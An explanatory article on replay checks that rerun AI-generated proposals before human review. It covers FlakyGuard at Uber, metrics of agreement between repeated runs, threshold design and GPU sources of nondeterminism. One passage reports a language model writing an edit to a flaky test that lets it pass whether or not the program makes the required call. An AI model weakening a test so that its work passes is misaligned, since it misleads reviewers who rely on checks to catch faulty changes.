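# Replay checks on AI-generated proposals before human review, and what repeatability shows

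## What a replay check is and where it sits before human review

A replay check is a filter between an AI system and the person who has to approve its work. The system's proposal may be a code change, a new test, a bug report, a decision on a customer's case, or the result of an experiment. Before anyone reads it, a pipeline repeats some part of the run under stated conditions, compares the outcome with the first one, and discards the proposal if they disagree. Rerunning tests and repeating experiments are long-standing practices, but it is newer for the proposal to come from a language model, as it often does now. A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, and it may respond differently to the same request.

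### One code change, from ticket to reviewer

Uber keeps more than 100 million lines of code in the Go programming language in a single repository. Some of the tests are flaky, meaning they pass on some runs and fail on others although nothing relevant has changed. *FlakyGuard* (Li, Behrang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that repairs such tests. In one example, a test should pass only if the program calls a function named UpdateInfo. The program makes that call in a background task, and on a busy machine the test can finish before the task does, so it fails even though the program would have made the call.

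FlakyGuard first runs the test 1,000 times to catch a failure. If the test never fails, it runs the surrounding group of tests 1,000 times. If that also produces no failure, it stops, because it would have no failure to check a repair against. Once it has a failure, it traces which functions call which, uses a language model to select the relevant ones, and sends the model the error message and that code. The model returns a diagnosis and an edit. In the UpdateInfo case, the edit makes the test wait until the background task signals that it has finished.

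In the replay check, the pipeline compiles the edited code and runs the test as many times as it did when looking for the failure. If any run ends in an error or timeout, the pipeline reverts the edit and starts another attempt. A fix goes to a developer for review only if every run passes. Over six months, FlakyGuard produced fixes for 47.6% of the flaky tests whose failures it could reproduce, and developers accepted 51.8% of those fixes. The rest had also passed every rerun, though developers may have left some aside for reasons other than the fix being wrong.

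Even a thousand runs can miss a rare failure. If runs are independent, a test that fails once in a thousand runs on average has about a 37% chance (0.999^1000) of passing them all.

Other pipelines also check proposals before human review but require less repetition. *Dynamic Cogeneration of Bug Reproduction Test in Agentic Program Repair* (2026) describes Google's repair agent Passerine, which rejects patches that fail to build or fail their tests and sends human reviewers at most one patch per bug. *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (2025) reports that a person at Meta sees a patch only after the broken test passes, a second model judges the patch to be of reasonable quality, and the company's automated build and test system approves it. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026), a study of unneeded edits, counts a patch's own test command as repeatably passing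 if it passes twice in a row with the same, non-zero number of passing tests. Requiring a non-zero number is sensible because a command that finds no tests to run may also report success.

### Why reviewers need a filter

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. Partway through, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer (a pull request is a code change awaiting approval). Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 volume, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so the load on each reviewer doubled.

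The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to about 21%. Without a filter, then, a proposal often gets a quick approval with no comment, or no human review at all. Reverts of merged changes did not become more common, which counts against a sudden collapse in quality, although He and colleagues note that this measure misses many defects.

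This is a single company that is unusually enthusiastic about AI and has no cap on its AI budget, but developers elsewhere have the same complaint. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 developers at a large multinational. Among those who could compare with the time before AI-assisted coding, 56% said keeping up with review volume had become harder and 22% said it had become easier. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers 224 organisations, also finds human review declining as traces of AI automation increase, though the gap between AI-written and other changes disappears after weighting by contributor.

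A replay check uses machine time to save reviewers reading time, but it will not remove everything that tires them. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 40% of respondents reported more subtly incorrect code than before and 26% reported less, and interviewees described changes of this kind that had passed their tests. One AI-written change fixed the reported problem but damaged the way people view their mail, which the team realised only after merging it. Rerunning the same tests would not have exposed the damage.

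### Three operations under one name

Engineers use "replay" for at least three operations, and a pass means something different in each.

*Regeneration* means sending the model the same input with the same settings and comparing the new proposal with the old one. A pass shows that the model's answer was stable across those runs under those settings. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) uses the word in roughly this sense, to mean executing again under a stated configuration and comparing the result with the retained records. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026), which describes a recorder for AI agents, calls running the request again "a new experiment, not a reproduction", because a company that rents out access to a model can change the model without notice.

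Regeneration is especially awkward for code because two different patches can both be right. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (Mandl, Mandl and Häusl, 2026) describes a hypothetical coding agent that adds a check on bank account numbers to a payment service three times from the same starting point. The first and third runs produce differently structured code that meets all seven acceptance conditions. The second fails because it uses a software library that is not on the approved list. All three proposals differ as text, but the first and third are equivalent in the properties that matter for approval. Someone therefore has to decide before the rerun what must match.

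In *re-execution*, the pipeline runs the finished proposal again without calling the model, as FlakyGuard does with its edited test. A pass shows that the proposal behaves the same way each time under the conditions of the check. It doesn't show whether the model would write the same patch again, but that hardly matters for a code change, because the team will merge the patch that was checked.

*Playback* reconstructs a run from its record, using stored model and tool responses instead of live ones. A pass shows that the record holds enough to rebuild the run. It cannot show that the model would respond the same way again, because playback doesn't call the model. The system in *The Log is the Agent* (2026) stores each model response under a hash (a short fingerprint) of the entire request. When an identical request occurs during playback, the system returns the stored response instead of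 making a new call.

Replacing only the model's responses is not enough to replay a workload that uses tools. In an evaluation of an earlier release of NovaFabric, Seyedkazemi Ardebili reports that playback made no live model calls in any of ten scenarios, yet only two of ten workloads that used tools ran to completion. The software substituted recorded model responses but sent tool calls to the live environment. The later release can also serve recorded tool results, but it has not yet been evaluated.

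Confusing these operations leads to overstated claims, typically by treating a successful playback as evidence that the model is consistent. *PACE* (2026), a paper on controlling what tool-using agents may do, avoids this by reporting the operations separately. Its ordinary replay uses stored model outputs and succeeds only if every deterministic field matches. A live mode repeats the model calls and is reported as a non-deterministic replication.

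### What a pipeline can hold fixed

Variation enters at the level of the token, the word or fragment of a word that a language model handles as one unit. For every token that could come next, the model computes a score *z*. The software around it turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token, appends it to the text and starts over. A setting called temperature, *T*, controls how strongly the draw favours the leading candidates:

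p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T), with the sum running over all tokens j.

If the best candidate token scores one point above the runner-up, it is 2.7 times as probable at a temperature of 1 and about 22,000 times as probable at 0.1. By convention, a temperature of zero means greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. Above zero, the token is drawn using a random-number generator, which starts from a value called the seed. Pinning the seed produces the same sequence of random numbers each time.

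An agent runs a model in a loop. The model's output names a tool to use, such as a file search, a test runner or a customer lookup. The surrounding program runs the tool and adds the result to the model's next input. One different token early on can therefore lead to a different lookup, and then to a different decision.

| What stays fixed | Difference this removes |
|---|---|
| Model version | Changes the provider makes behind an unchanged name |
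| Prompt, including standing instructions and tool descriptions | Differences in the request itself |
| Sampling settings, such as temperature | Differences in how tokens are drawn from the same scores |
| Seed | Luck in the draw, provided the probabilities are the same |
| Code, including libraries and the operating environment | Changes in the program under test or in the software around the model |
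| Data | New, missing or edited records |
| Tool responses | Changes in the outside systems the agent consults |
| Clock | Behaviour that depends on the date or time of day |
| Hardware and the way it groups requests | Small numerical differences in the model's calculations |

Recording a setting in a log does not ensure that the model used it. In the experiments that Khatchadourian analyses, the logs for Anthropic's models recorded a temperature of zero, but the requests never included a temperature, so the results reflect the provider's default. He also warns that a seed does not guarantee an exact repeat. Exact replay depends largely on control over the machine that runs the model. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) reports that hosted models vary even at temperature zero and that some current ones may not accept a temperature at all, whereas a local model handling a single stream of requests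 with a fixed seed replayed exactly.

Canned tool responses work only while the agent keeps making the same calls, so the pipeline needs a rule for calls that match none of them. If tools can change a simulated database, someone also has to reset it between attempts. Code that reads the current time is easier to overlook. In the system that *The Log is the Agent* describes, such code passes the permissive replay mode but fails the strict one, which identifies the offending event.

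A pipeline should not freeze everything it can, because doing so can hide faults. When Li and colleagues looked for flaky failures, they turned on an option that adds randomness to the order in which background tasks run. If they had frozen that order instead, the faulty UpdateInfo test might have passed every time.

### Reliability and validity

Suppose a bathroom scale reads three kilograms too high. Someone who weighs 70 kilograms steps on it ten times, and it shows 73 each time. The scale is reliable, because it gives the same result each time, but it is not valid, because the result is wrong. An eleventh weighing would not reveal the error, and finding it requires an object of known weight or another scale.

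A replay check reruns an AI-generated proposal to see whether it gives the same result each time, but a repeatable result can still be wrong. Li and colleagues found that when the model received the flaky UpdateInfo test without the program code behind it, it produced an edit that lets the test pass whether or not the program calls UpdateInfo. The edit removed the flakiness, but the test could no longer detect a missing call, which was its purpose. Rerunning the test cannot distinguish this edit from the correct repair. A reviewer might spot the problem, or an engineer could delete the call on purpose and see whether the test still passes.

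A related risk is that tests written by a model can rest on the same misreading of the task as the patch they check, in which case the patch will pass them on every run. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports an experiment on 449 tasks in which patches had to pass generated tests before facing a withheld evaluation. Of the initial patches that passed the generated tests, 50 of 229 (22%) from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 58 of 176 (33%) from GPT-4o failed the withheld evaluation. These percentages should not be read as error rates for current systems, because the models are older and the withheld evaluation is itself only a benchmark, but the risk of a shared misreading does not depend on the exact figures.

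A failed replay can be more informative than a pass, depending on the proposal. If an agent escalates a case on one run and dismisses it on the next, given the same evidence, at most one of those decisions can be right, assuming the case has a single right answer. If an agent writes a different patch on a second run, the two patches may both be fine, so the mismatch is weak evidence about the quality of either. But if a finished patch's tests fail on one run in fifty, there is a problem in the patch, the tests or the environment, and the reviewer would want to know which.

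## How agreement between repeated runs is measured

Suppose an agent reads payment alerts and proposes to escalate or dismiss each one. An engineer runs it ten times on the same alert, with the same input and settings. Eight runs propose escalation and two propose dismissal. Common measures of agreement score these ten runs anywhere from 0 to 0.80, so whether the result counts as stable depends on the measure.

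### What counts as the same result

Every measure of agreement between results starts from exact match, which checks whether two results match. This is trivial for one-word labels. For longer proposals, Mandl and colleagues represent the choice of what must match as a function π that keeps only the properties later steps of the process use. They treat two results y and y′ as equivalent when π(y) = π(y′). For a code change, π might keep the tested behaviour, the affected interfaces and any new dependencies.

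Khatchadourian warns against dropping fields from the comparison merely to improve the score. He notes that the order of fields in a tool's input may not matter, but a changed account number usually does. He also distinguishes missing data from results that were actually empty, since otherwise two runs with lost logs would count as a match.

Measuring agreement also requires a rule for how to count crashed runs. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of business workflows with 507 tasks and 20 attempts at each, counts system errors as failed attempts. This makes sense for judging a whole service, but it mixes outages with variation in the agent's decisions, so an agent whose connection failed every time would look perfectly consistent.

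### Ten runs, five scores

In the table, n is the number of runs, n(j) is the number that gave result j, and p(j) = n(j)/n.

| Measure | Formula | Score for 8 A and 2 B | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1 if two results are the same, otherwise 0 | 1 for two A runs, 0 for an A and a B | Did this rerun reproduce that run? |
| Modal agreement | largest n(j) / n | 0.80 | How common is the most common result? |
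| Pairwise agreement | Σ n(j)(n(j) − 1) / (n(n − 1)) | 29/45 = 0.64 | How often do two runs agree? |
| Unanimity | 1 if all n results are the same, otherwise 0 | 0 | Did every run agree? |
| Entropy | −Σ p(j) log₂ p(j) | 0.72 bits | How widely do the results spread? |

Pairwise agreement is the measure closest to the simplest replay check, which runs the agent twice and compares the results. Ten runs make 45 pairs. Both runs escalate the alert in 28 of them and both dismiss it in one, so a check that drew two of these runs at random would pass the alert 64% of the time.

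Khatchadourian also defines agreement with a reference run, a score that depends heavily on which run the engineer picks. Seven of the other nine runs match if the reference is an escalation (0.78), but only one matches if it is a dismissal (0.11). The average over all ten possible references is again 0.64.

Modal agreement is easy to explain, but it overstates consistency when there are few runs. With two possible labels and three runs, it cannot fall below 2/3, and an agent that chose labels by coin toss would average 0.75. The same agent's pairwise agreement would average 0.50 regardless of the number of runs.

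Entropy is most useful when many different results are possible. With two labels, it ranges from 0 when all runs agree to 1 bit when they split evenly. If one of the two dismissals had instead been a request for more information, modal agreement would stay at 0.80 and pairwise agreement would fall slightly to 0.62, but entropy would rise to 0.92 bits. Entropy estimated from a small number of runs tends to be too low, because rare results may not have appeared yet.

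In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) instead score how consistently an agent succeeds or fails on a task. If p is the share of runs that succeed, their outcome consistency is (2p − 1)², which is 1 when the agent always succeeds or always fails and 0 for an even split. The ten-run alert would score 0.36 whichever label is correct. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task of two benchmarks. Consistency was low throughout, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones. Over five runs, an agent with a random 50% chance of success on each run would average 0.2, not 0. An agent that gives five different wrong answers would score 1, because it always fails.

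### Unanimity falls as runs are added

Over a set of cases, unanimity is the share on which every run agrees. Khatchadourian gives an example in which an agent returns one label with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, independently each time. The chance that k runs all agree is then

0.9^k + 0.1^k,

which is 73% for three runs and 43% for eight. At twenty runs it would be 12%. The agent is the same throughout, and extra runs only give it more chances to disagree with itself. A claim of 73% unanimity therefore means little without the number of runs, and two systems are comparable only at the same number.

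Where the numbers differ, an engineer can scale the longer record down. Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a. The share of k-run subsets in which all runs agree is

Σ C(n(j), k) / C(n, k).

For the ten-run alert and k = 3, this gives 56/120, or 47%. Setting k = 2 gives pairwise agreement, and setting k = n gives unanimity over the whole record.

Extra runs can also distinguish agents that score the same with fewer runs. Suppose one agent has the 0.9 and 0.1 split on every case, while another always gives the same answer on 73% of cases and never repeats an answer on the rest. Both score 73% at three runs. At eight runs, the first drops to 43% and the second stays at 73%. This matters for designing the filter, because a check can reliably remove the second agent's unsteady cases, whereas every proposal from the first carries the same modest risk.

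### When nearly every case gets the same label

Most payment alerts are false alarms, so suppose the agent dismisses 95% of them. Two runs that assigned labels at random in those proportions, without reading the alerts, would agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of cases. If the agent's pairwise agreement is 92%, reading the alerts has raised agreement by only 1.5 percentage points.

Chance-corrected measures take this into account. Kappa is

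κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e),

where P_o is the observed agreement and P_e is the agreement expected by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. With more than two runs per case, the version known as Fleiss' kappa takes P_o as the average pairwise agreement and P_e as the sum of the squared overall label shares. In the example κ = (0.92 − 0.905)/0.095 = 0.16. Had the labels split evenly between escalate and dismiss, the same 92% would give 0.84.

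Kappa is low because the two runs rarely escalate the same alerts, which a reviewer would notice. The first run escalates 5% of alerts. The two runs disagree on 8%, and in half of those the first run escalates and the second dismisses. The second run therefore dismisses four of every five alerts that the first escalates. If only escalations go to a person, a single rerun would overturn most of what that person was about to read, even though the runs agree on 92% of all alerts.

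Krippendorff's alpha is based on disagreement instead of agreement. It is calculated as α = 1 − D_o/D_e, where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha can be used when cases have different numbers of runs, and for numerical results it can count 3 against 4 as a smaller disagreement than 3 against 9.

Both coefficients describe a set of cases and are useless for a single one. For the ten-run alert alone, alpha is exactly 0 because the observed pairs and the chance pairs are the same. If every run on every case gives the same label, both formulas become zero divided by zero. When one label is very rare, a few changed results can shift either coefficient substantially, so the raw counts should appear with it.

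### One success, or success every time

Where a benchmark supplies the right answer, researchers usually measure repeated success. The older metric, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of simulated customer service, introduced pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the chance that all k succeed. If each attempt at a task independently succeeds with probability p, then

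pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

From c successes in n recorded attempts, the unbiased estimates are

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k) and pass^k = C(c, k)/C(n, k),

averaged over tasks. If escalation is the right decision on the ten-run alert, pass@3 is 100% and pass^3 is 47%. If dismissal is right, pass@3 is 53% and pass^3 is 0. Every agreement score in the earlier table stays the same either way.

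The right metric depends on what happens after the runs. A coding agent can fail several times if trustworthy tests pick out the patch that works, so pass@k is a fair measure of it. An agent handling a customer's refund request gets one attempt, and the company needs it to succeed for the next customer as well.

The two can differ widely. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times on each of 500 real software issues. One agent, built on the open model DeepSWE-preview, solved 34.4% of issues on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% on all five. If every issue had the same 34.4% chance of being solved, the last two figures would be about 88% and 0.5%. The successes therefore cluster on certain issues, so the calculation has to be done for each task before averaging, rather than by raising the overall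 success rate to a power.

An agent can also be consistent because it fails every time. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks into those an agent solves on every run, on some runs, and on none; results are equally consistent in the first and last groups. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage analytical work, GPT-6 Astra had equal pass^3 and pass@3 in one category, so it solved each task there on either all three attempts or none. In another category, 11 of 13 agents had a pass^3 of zero, and the failures recurred across attempts.

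Estimates of pass^k are unreliable when k is close to the number of recorded runs. *AgentWorld* (2026) takes an agent with eight successes in ten trials, computes a pass^8 of 2.2%, and interprets this as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. Raising the observed success rate to the eighth power gives 17% instead. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, show that this second method gives estimates that are too high on average, because it reuses recorded runs as if they were new ones. The unbiased method, which produces the 2.2% figure, gives estimates that vary widely. If the true success rate is 80%, so that the true pass^8 is 17%, their variance formula gives an estimate from ten runs a standard error of 30 percentage points. Ten runs are therefore too few to forecast eight successes in a row by either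 method. According to *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking tasks, any such forecast also requires the attempts to be independent and made under the same conditions.

### Numerical scores: runs and cases vary separately

Some proposals include a number, such as a risk score or a measured speed-up. For one case with k runs, the standard error of the average is s/√k, where s is the standard deviation between runs. It indicates how far the average would typically move if the engineer repeated all k runs.

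An average over many cases has a second source of uncertainty, because another set of cases might have been easier or harder. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two. With n independently chosen cases and k runs of each,

variance of the average = (V_cases + V_runs/k) / n,

where V_cases is the variance of the cases' true means and V_runs is the average variance between runs of the same case. The standard error is the square root. In Miller's example the scores are pass or fail and the cases' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes V_cases 1/12 and V_runs 1/6. Going from one run per case to two removes a third of the variance, and four runs remove half. No number of reruns can remove more than two thirds, because the remainder comes from the choice of cases.

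A common mistake is to count every run as an independent case. The correct standard error is calculated by averaging the runs of each case, then dividing the standard deviation of those averages by √n, where n is the number of cases. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each, and the average success rate was 48%. The standard error was 7.3 percentage points when they treated the tasks as the units, but 2.5 when they treated all 400 runs as independent.

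When the total number of runs is fixed, adding cases usually gives a more precise estimate than repeating each case more often. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways to divide 400 runs when V_cases is five times V_runs. Running 100 cases four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running 10 cases 40 times each. This applies to evaluating an agent, but a replay check evaluates one proposal, and runs on other alerts cannot show whether the result for this alert is stable.

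Mustahsan and colleagues also recommend the intraclass correlation, V_cases / (V_cases + V_runs), as a measure of consistency. They ran two models with web search 64 times on each of the 26 hardest questions in GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. GPT-4o answered 6.6% correctly with an intraclass correlation of 0.30, and GPT-5 answered 44.2% correctly with 0.63, which they interpret as a gain in consistency. But these figures imply that two GPT-5 runs on the same question would agree on success or failure about 82% of the time, compared with about 91% for GPT-4o, which nearly always failed. GPT-5 has the higher intraclass correlation because its results separate easy questions from hard ones more clearly, even though a rerun is more likely to change an individual result. For pass-or-fail results, the intraclass correlation behaves much like kappa, so it also depends on the mix of cases.

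These variances matter whenever an AI system proposes a change on the grounds that it raised a benchmark score. Bjarnason and colleagues found that the scores of identical agents differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of ten runs. To detect a true improvement of δ points with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, each version needs about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/δ²

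runs, where σ is the standard deviation between runs. With σ at 1.5 points, the median in their experiments, a two-point gain needs 9 runs of each version and a one-point gain needs 36. Even then the result covers only those 500 issues. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, stresses that rerunning the same questions cannot show how much the score would change with a different, equally good set.

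### After n runs with no disagreement

Suppose a finished test passes five times out of five. If it fails with probability p on each independent run, the chance of five passes is (1 − p)^5, which stays above 5% until p reaches 45%. So the five passes are compatible, at the 95% level, with a test that fails nearly half the time. For n passes the upper bound on the failure rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/n),

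which is close to 3/n when n is large. The exact bound is 63% for three runs, 45% for five and 26% for ten. It takes 59 runs without a failure to bring it below 5%. FlakyGuard's 1,000 passes bring it down to 0.3%.

The usual standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), is uninformative when all runs have the same outcome. Milletarì and Kundu note that the estimate is then zero, but that this does not establish that the true probability is 0 or 1. A dashboard that prints "100% ± 0" after five runs therefore understates the uncertainty.

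The bound also assumes that the engineer named the required result in advance, as with a test that must pass. If any repeated label counts as agreement, the evidence is even weaker. An agent that chooses between two labels by coin toss produces five identical labels 6.25% of the time (2 × 0.5^5), so five matching regenerations do not rule out a coin toss at the 5% level. If the provider returns a stored answer to repeated requests, five runs provide no more information than one.

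### Setting the threshold

A replay check turns these measures into a rule, such as "at least m of k reruns must match the original". If each rerun matches with probability p, a proposal passes with probability

Σ C(k, i) p^i (1 − p)^(k − i), summed from i = m to k.

The table applies this to two hypothetical kinds of proposal, stable ones that match on 95% of reruns and unstable ones that match on 60%.

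| Matches required | Stable proposals discarded | Unstable proposals let through |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 60% |
| 3 of 3 | 14% | 22% |
| 5 of 5 | 23% | 8% |
| at least 4 of 5 | 2% | 34% |
| at least 9 of 10 | 9% | 5% |
| 10 of 10 | 40% | 0.6% |

Requiring more matches in a row keeps out more unstable proposals but discards more stable ones. Allowing one mismatch in five has the opposite effect. Using more runs can improve both columns. A nine-of-ten rule does better than three-of-three on each, but takes more than three times as much computation. If the rule requires every run to match, the pipeline can save some computation by stopping at the first mismatch. A ten-of-ten rule would need an average of about 2.5 reruns to reject or pass an unstable proposal, and about eight for a stable one.

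How much agreement to require depends on what a mismatch means. It is reasonable for FlakyGuard to require all runs to agree, because a repaired test that still fails occasionally has the fault the repair was meant to remove. Some variation is acceptable in an agent that ranks alerts for a person to read. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting the minimum acceptable results before the runs begin and suggests extra runs where results vary or mistakes would have serious consequences. If a team keeps adding runs until the score clears the minimum, the threshold's stated error rates no longer hold.

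Resubmission weakens a threshold in a similar way. Under the three-of-three rule, an unstable proposal has a 22% chance of passing on the first try but a 52% chance of passing at least once in three tries. If a pipeline allows retries, its threshold should account for them.

Numerical scores need a further cut-off, the lowest score that counts as a pass. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for autonomous agents, normally sets it at 0.75 and ranks agents by how many tasks they pass on all three attempts. Moving the cut-off to 0.70 or 0.80 left the ranking nearly unchanged, with a rank correlation of at least 0.89 (1 would mean an identical order). Raising it to 0.90 changed the ranking more, and the correlation fell to 0.74.

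The table sorts proposals by stability, but some unstable proposals are good, such as correct patches whose text changes from run to run. Lowering m is a poor remedy for those, because the problem is the choice of what to compare. A team can find out how many good proposals a threshold discards only by sending a random sample of the discarded proposals to reviewers.

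## Why one prompt sent 1,000 times gave 80 different answers

A model can give different answers to the same prompt even when an engineer requests greedy decoding, which should produce the same text each time because the model always takes its most probable next token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) describes a test in which the company's engineers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, at a temperature of zero. They received 80 different answers, and the most common one came back 78 times.

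Modal agreement, the share of runs that gave the most common answer, was therefore 7.8%. A replay check that compared the text of two of these answers chosen at random would have failed at least 92% of the time.

All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where the text gives Feynman's place of birth, 992 answers continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Queens is part of New York City, so both are true. The other differences came later.

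### From rounding to a different word

Computers store most numbers to a limited number of significant digits and round after every operation, so the order of addition can change a sum:

(0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 = 0

0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) = 0.1

The bracketed sum in the first line takes 22 digits to write exactly. The usual computer format keeps about 16, so rounding removes the 0.1 before the subtraction.

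Language models often run in a much coarser format called BF16, which keeps two or three significant digits. The next number it can hold after 1 is about 1.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in this format. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is enough to round the total up to 1.0078 when 1 is added. If 0.0016 is added to 1 first, the result rounds back to 1, and the same happens when 0.0027 is added next.

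Rounding makes two runs differ only if the order of the additions changes. Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order to the way a graphics processor (GPU) schedules its parallel threads. Thinking Machines Lab disputes this. Its engineers ran one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same result each time, and they point out that a model generating text normally uses no operation whose result depends on which thread finishes first.

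They attribute the different answers to batching. A server with many users processes several requests together, and the small GPU programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, divide the work differently depending on the number of requests. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026) gives an example in which a kernel adds four numbers for one request. If the request is alone, the kernel splits the sum between two processors to keep both busy and computes (a + b) + (c + d). If three other requests arrive, there is enough work for each processor to take whole requests, and the kernel computes ((a + b) + c) + d. The two results may differ in their last digits.

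Other people's requests therefore affect the answer, although none of their text leaks into it. The server is deterministic in that the same set of requests would always produce the same set of answers, but each user controls only their own requests.

Rerunning a prompt can itself change the arithmetic. Serving software often saves its work on a recent prompt so that it can respond faster if the prompt is sent again. Xin, Feng and colleagues explain in *Detent* (2026) that reusing this work changes how the software groups later sums. A second run sent straight after the first can therefore differ, even if nobody else is using the server.

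These differences matter only when two tokens are nearly tied. In one case from Yuan and colleagues, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one configuration. In another, "have" was ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, however small the margin, so the two answers diverged from that word on.

The leading token is usually well ahead. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) measured its lead in the score z. The median lead was between 4 and 19, depending on the model, but about 1% of tokens led by less than 0.1. Moving the same calculation to another type of GPU changed the lead by a median of 0.063 in BF16.

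A long answer has many chances to hit a close call. If p is the chance that any one token flips, the chance that an answer of L tokens diverges somewhere is

1 − (1 − p)^L.

Cooper and colleagues estimate p as half the chance that the lead is smaller than the shift, because only a shift in one direction changes the winner. They find that roughly ρx of tokens have a lead below a small value x, with ρ between 0.06 and 0.17. If ρ is 0.1 and the shift is always 0.063, p is about 0.3%, and about 61% of 300-token answers and 96% of 1,000-token answers would diverge. Their full calculation typically overestimated the divergence they measured by a factor of about 1.5, which is close enough to support the explanation.

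By the same calculation, if better precision makes the shifts ten times smaller, flips become ten times rarer, but only exact agreement eliminates them.

Once two answers differ by a word, the model generates the rest of each from different text, even if the first difference was only between two names for the same city.

Using the same seed at a higher temperature doesn't solve the problem, because the seed fixes the random numbers but not the probabilities. If a rounding difference moves a token's probability from 50.1% to 49.9% and the random number falls between them, a different token is selected. The software also has to tie the random numbers to each request, as CoRun does, because a request's place in the batch can change during generation.

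### Precision, hardware and reasoning models

Yuan and colleagues measured how much these effects change test scores. NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, lists their study under its later title, *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. They ran four models with greedy decoding in 12 configurations, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. They also varied the number format, using BF16, FP16 (which keeps slightly more digits than BF16) and FP32 (which keeps about seven).

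The table shows results on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. The first two models are reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer.

| Model | Accuracy spread, BF16 | Accuracy spread, FP16 | Accuracy spread, FP32 | Length spread, BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 points | 5.74 | 0 | 9,190 tokens |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 points | 6.00 | 0 | 9,349 tokens |
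| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 points | 0 | 0 | 211 tokens |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 points | 1.30 | 0 | 119 tokens |

The spreads are standard deviations across the 12 configurations, so the gap between the best and worst configuration is larger. With only 30 problems, 9.15 points is a little under three problems. The length figures overstate the difference between the two kinds of model, because the reasoning models could write up to 32,768 tokens and the others only 2,048. But reasoning models have more chances to diverge, and Yuan and colleagues found that these models' two most likely tokens often had nearly equal probabilities.

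Token probabilities tended to vary more with four GPUs than with two, more with small batches than with large ones, and slightly more on the A100, an older data-centre GPU, than on the L40S.

Averaging many sampled answers makes a benchmark score more stable, but it doesn't make a single proposal more repeatable. At a temperature of 0.7, the first model's average score varied by 1.7 points across six configurations with 16 runs per problem, and by 0.4 points with 64 runs per problem.

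More precise arithmetic helps more directly. On a second set of mathematics problems, over 90% of the first model's answers diverged in BF16, but only 2.2% did in FP32. FP32 roughly doubles memory use and running time, so Yuan and colleagues built LayerCast, which stores the model's weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits for each calculation. LayerCast kept divergence below 3.4% and used 34% less memory than full FP32.

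Cooper and colleagues compared three types of GPU using three small models and four benchmarks. In BF16, between 31% and 100% of problems produced different text on at least two of the GPUs, depending on the model and benchmark. They also found a cause unrelated to arithmetic. The standard prompt template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date, so runs on either side of midnight used different prompts. Comparisons that spanned two days showed divergence of up to 37.6% where there would otherwise have been none. A check that inputs are frozen therefore needs to compare the final text that reaches the model, after the template is filled in.

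### Deterministic serving and its price

A batch-invariant kernel adds the numbers for a request in the same order no matter how many other requests are in the batch. Thinking Machines Lab wrote such kernels for the three kinds of operation that add up long lists of numbers.

One of them, attention, combines information from all the earlier tokens. With 1,000 earlier tokens, an ordinary kernel might split the work into four parts of 250 to keep four processors busy, and into a different number when the batch changes. The batch-invariant version always uses parts of 256 tokens, which gives three full parts and one of 232. With the batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers to the Feynman prompt were identical.

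Making the output deterministic slowed the model down. On one GPU, a smaller Qwen model took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests with the standard software and 55 seconds with the first deterministic version. A better attention kernel cut the deterministic time to 42 seconds, still 1.6 times the standard time.

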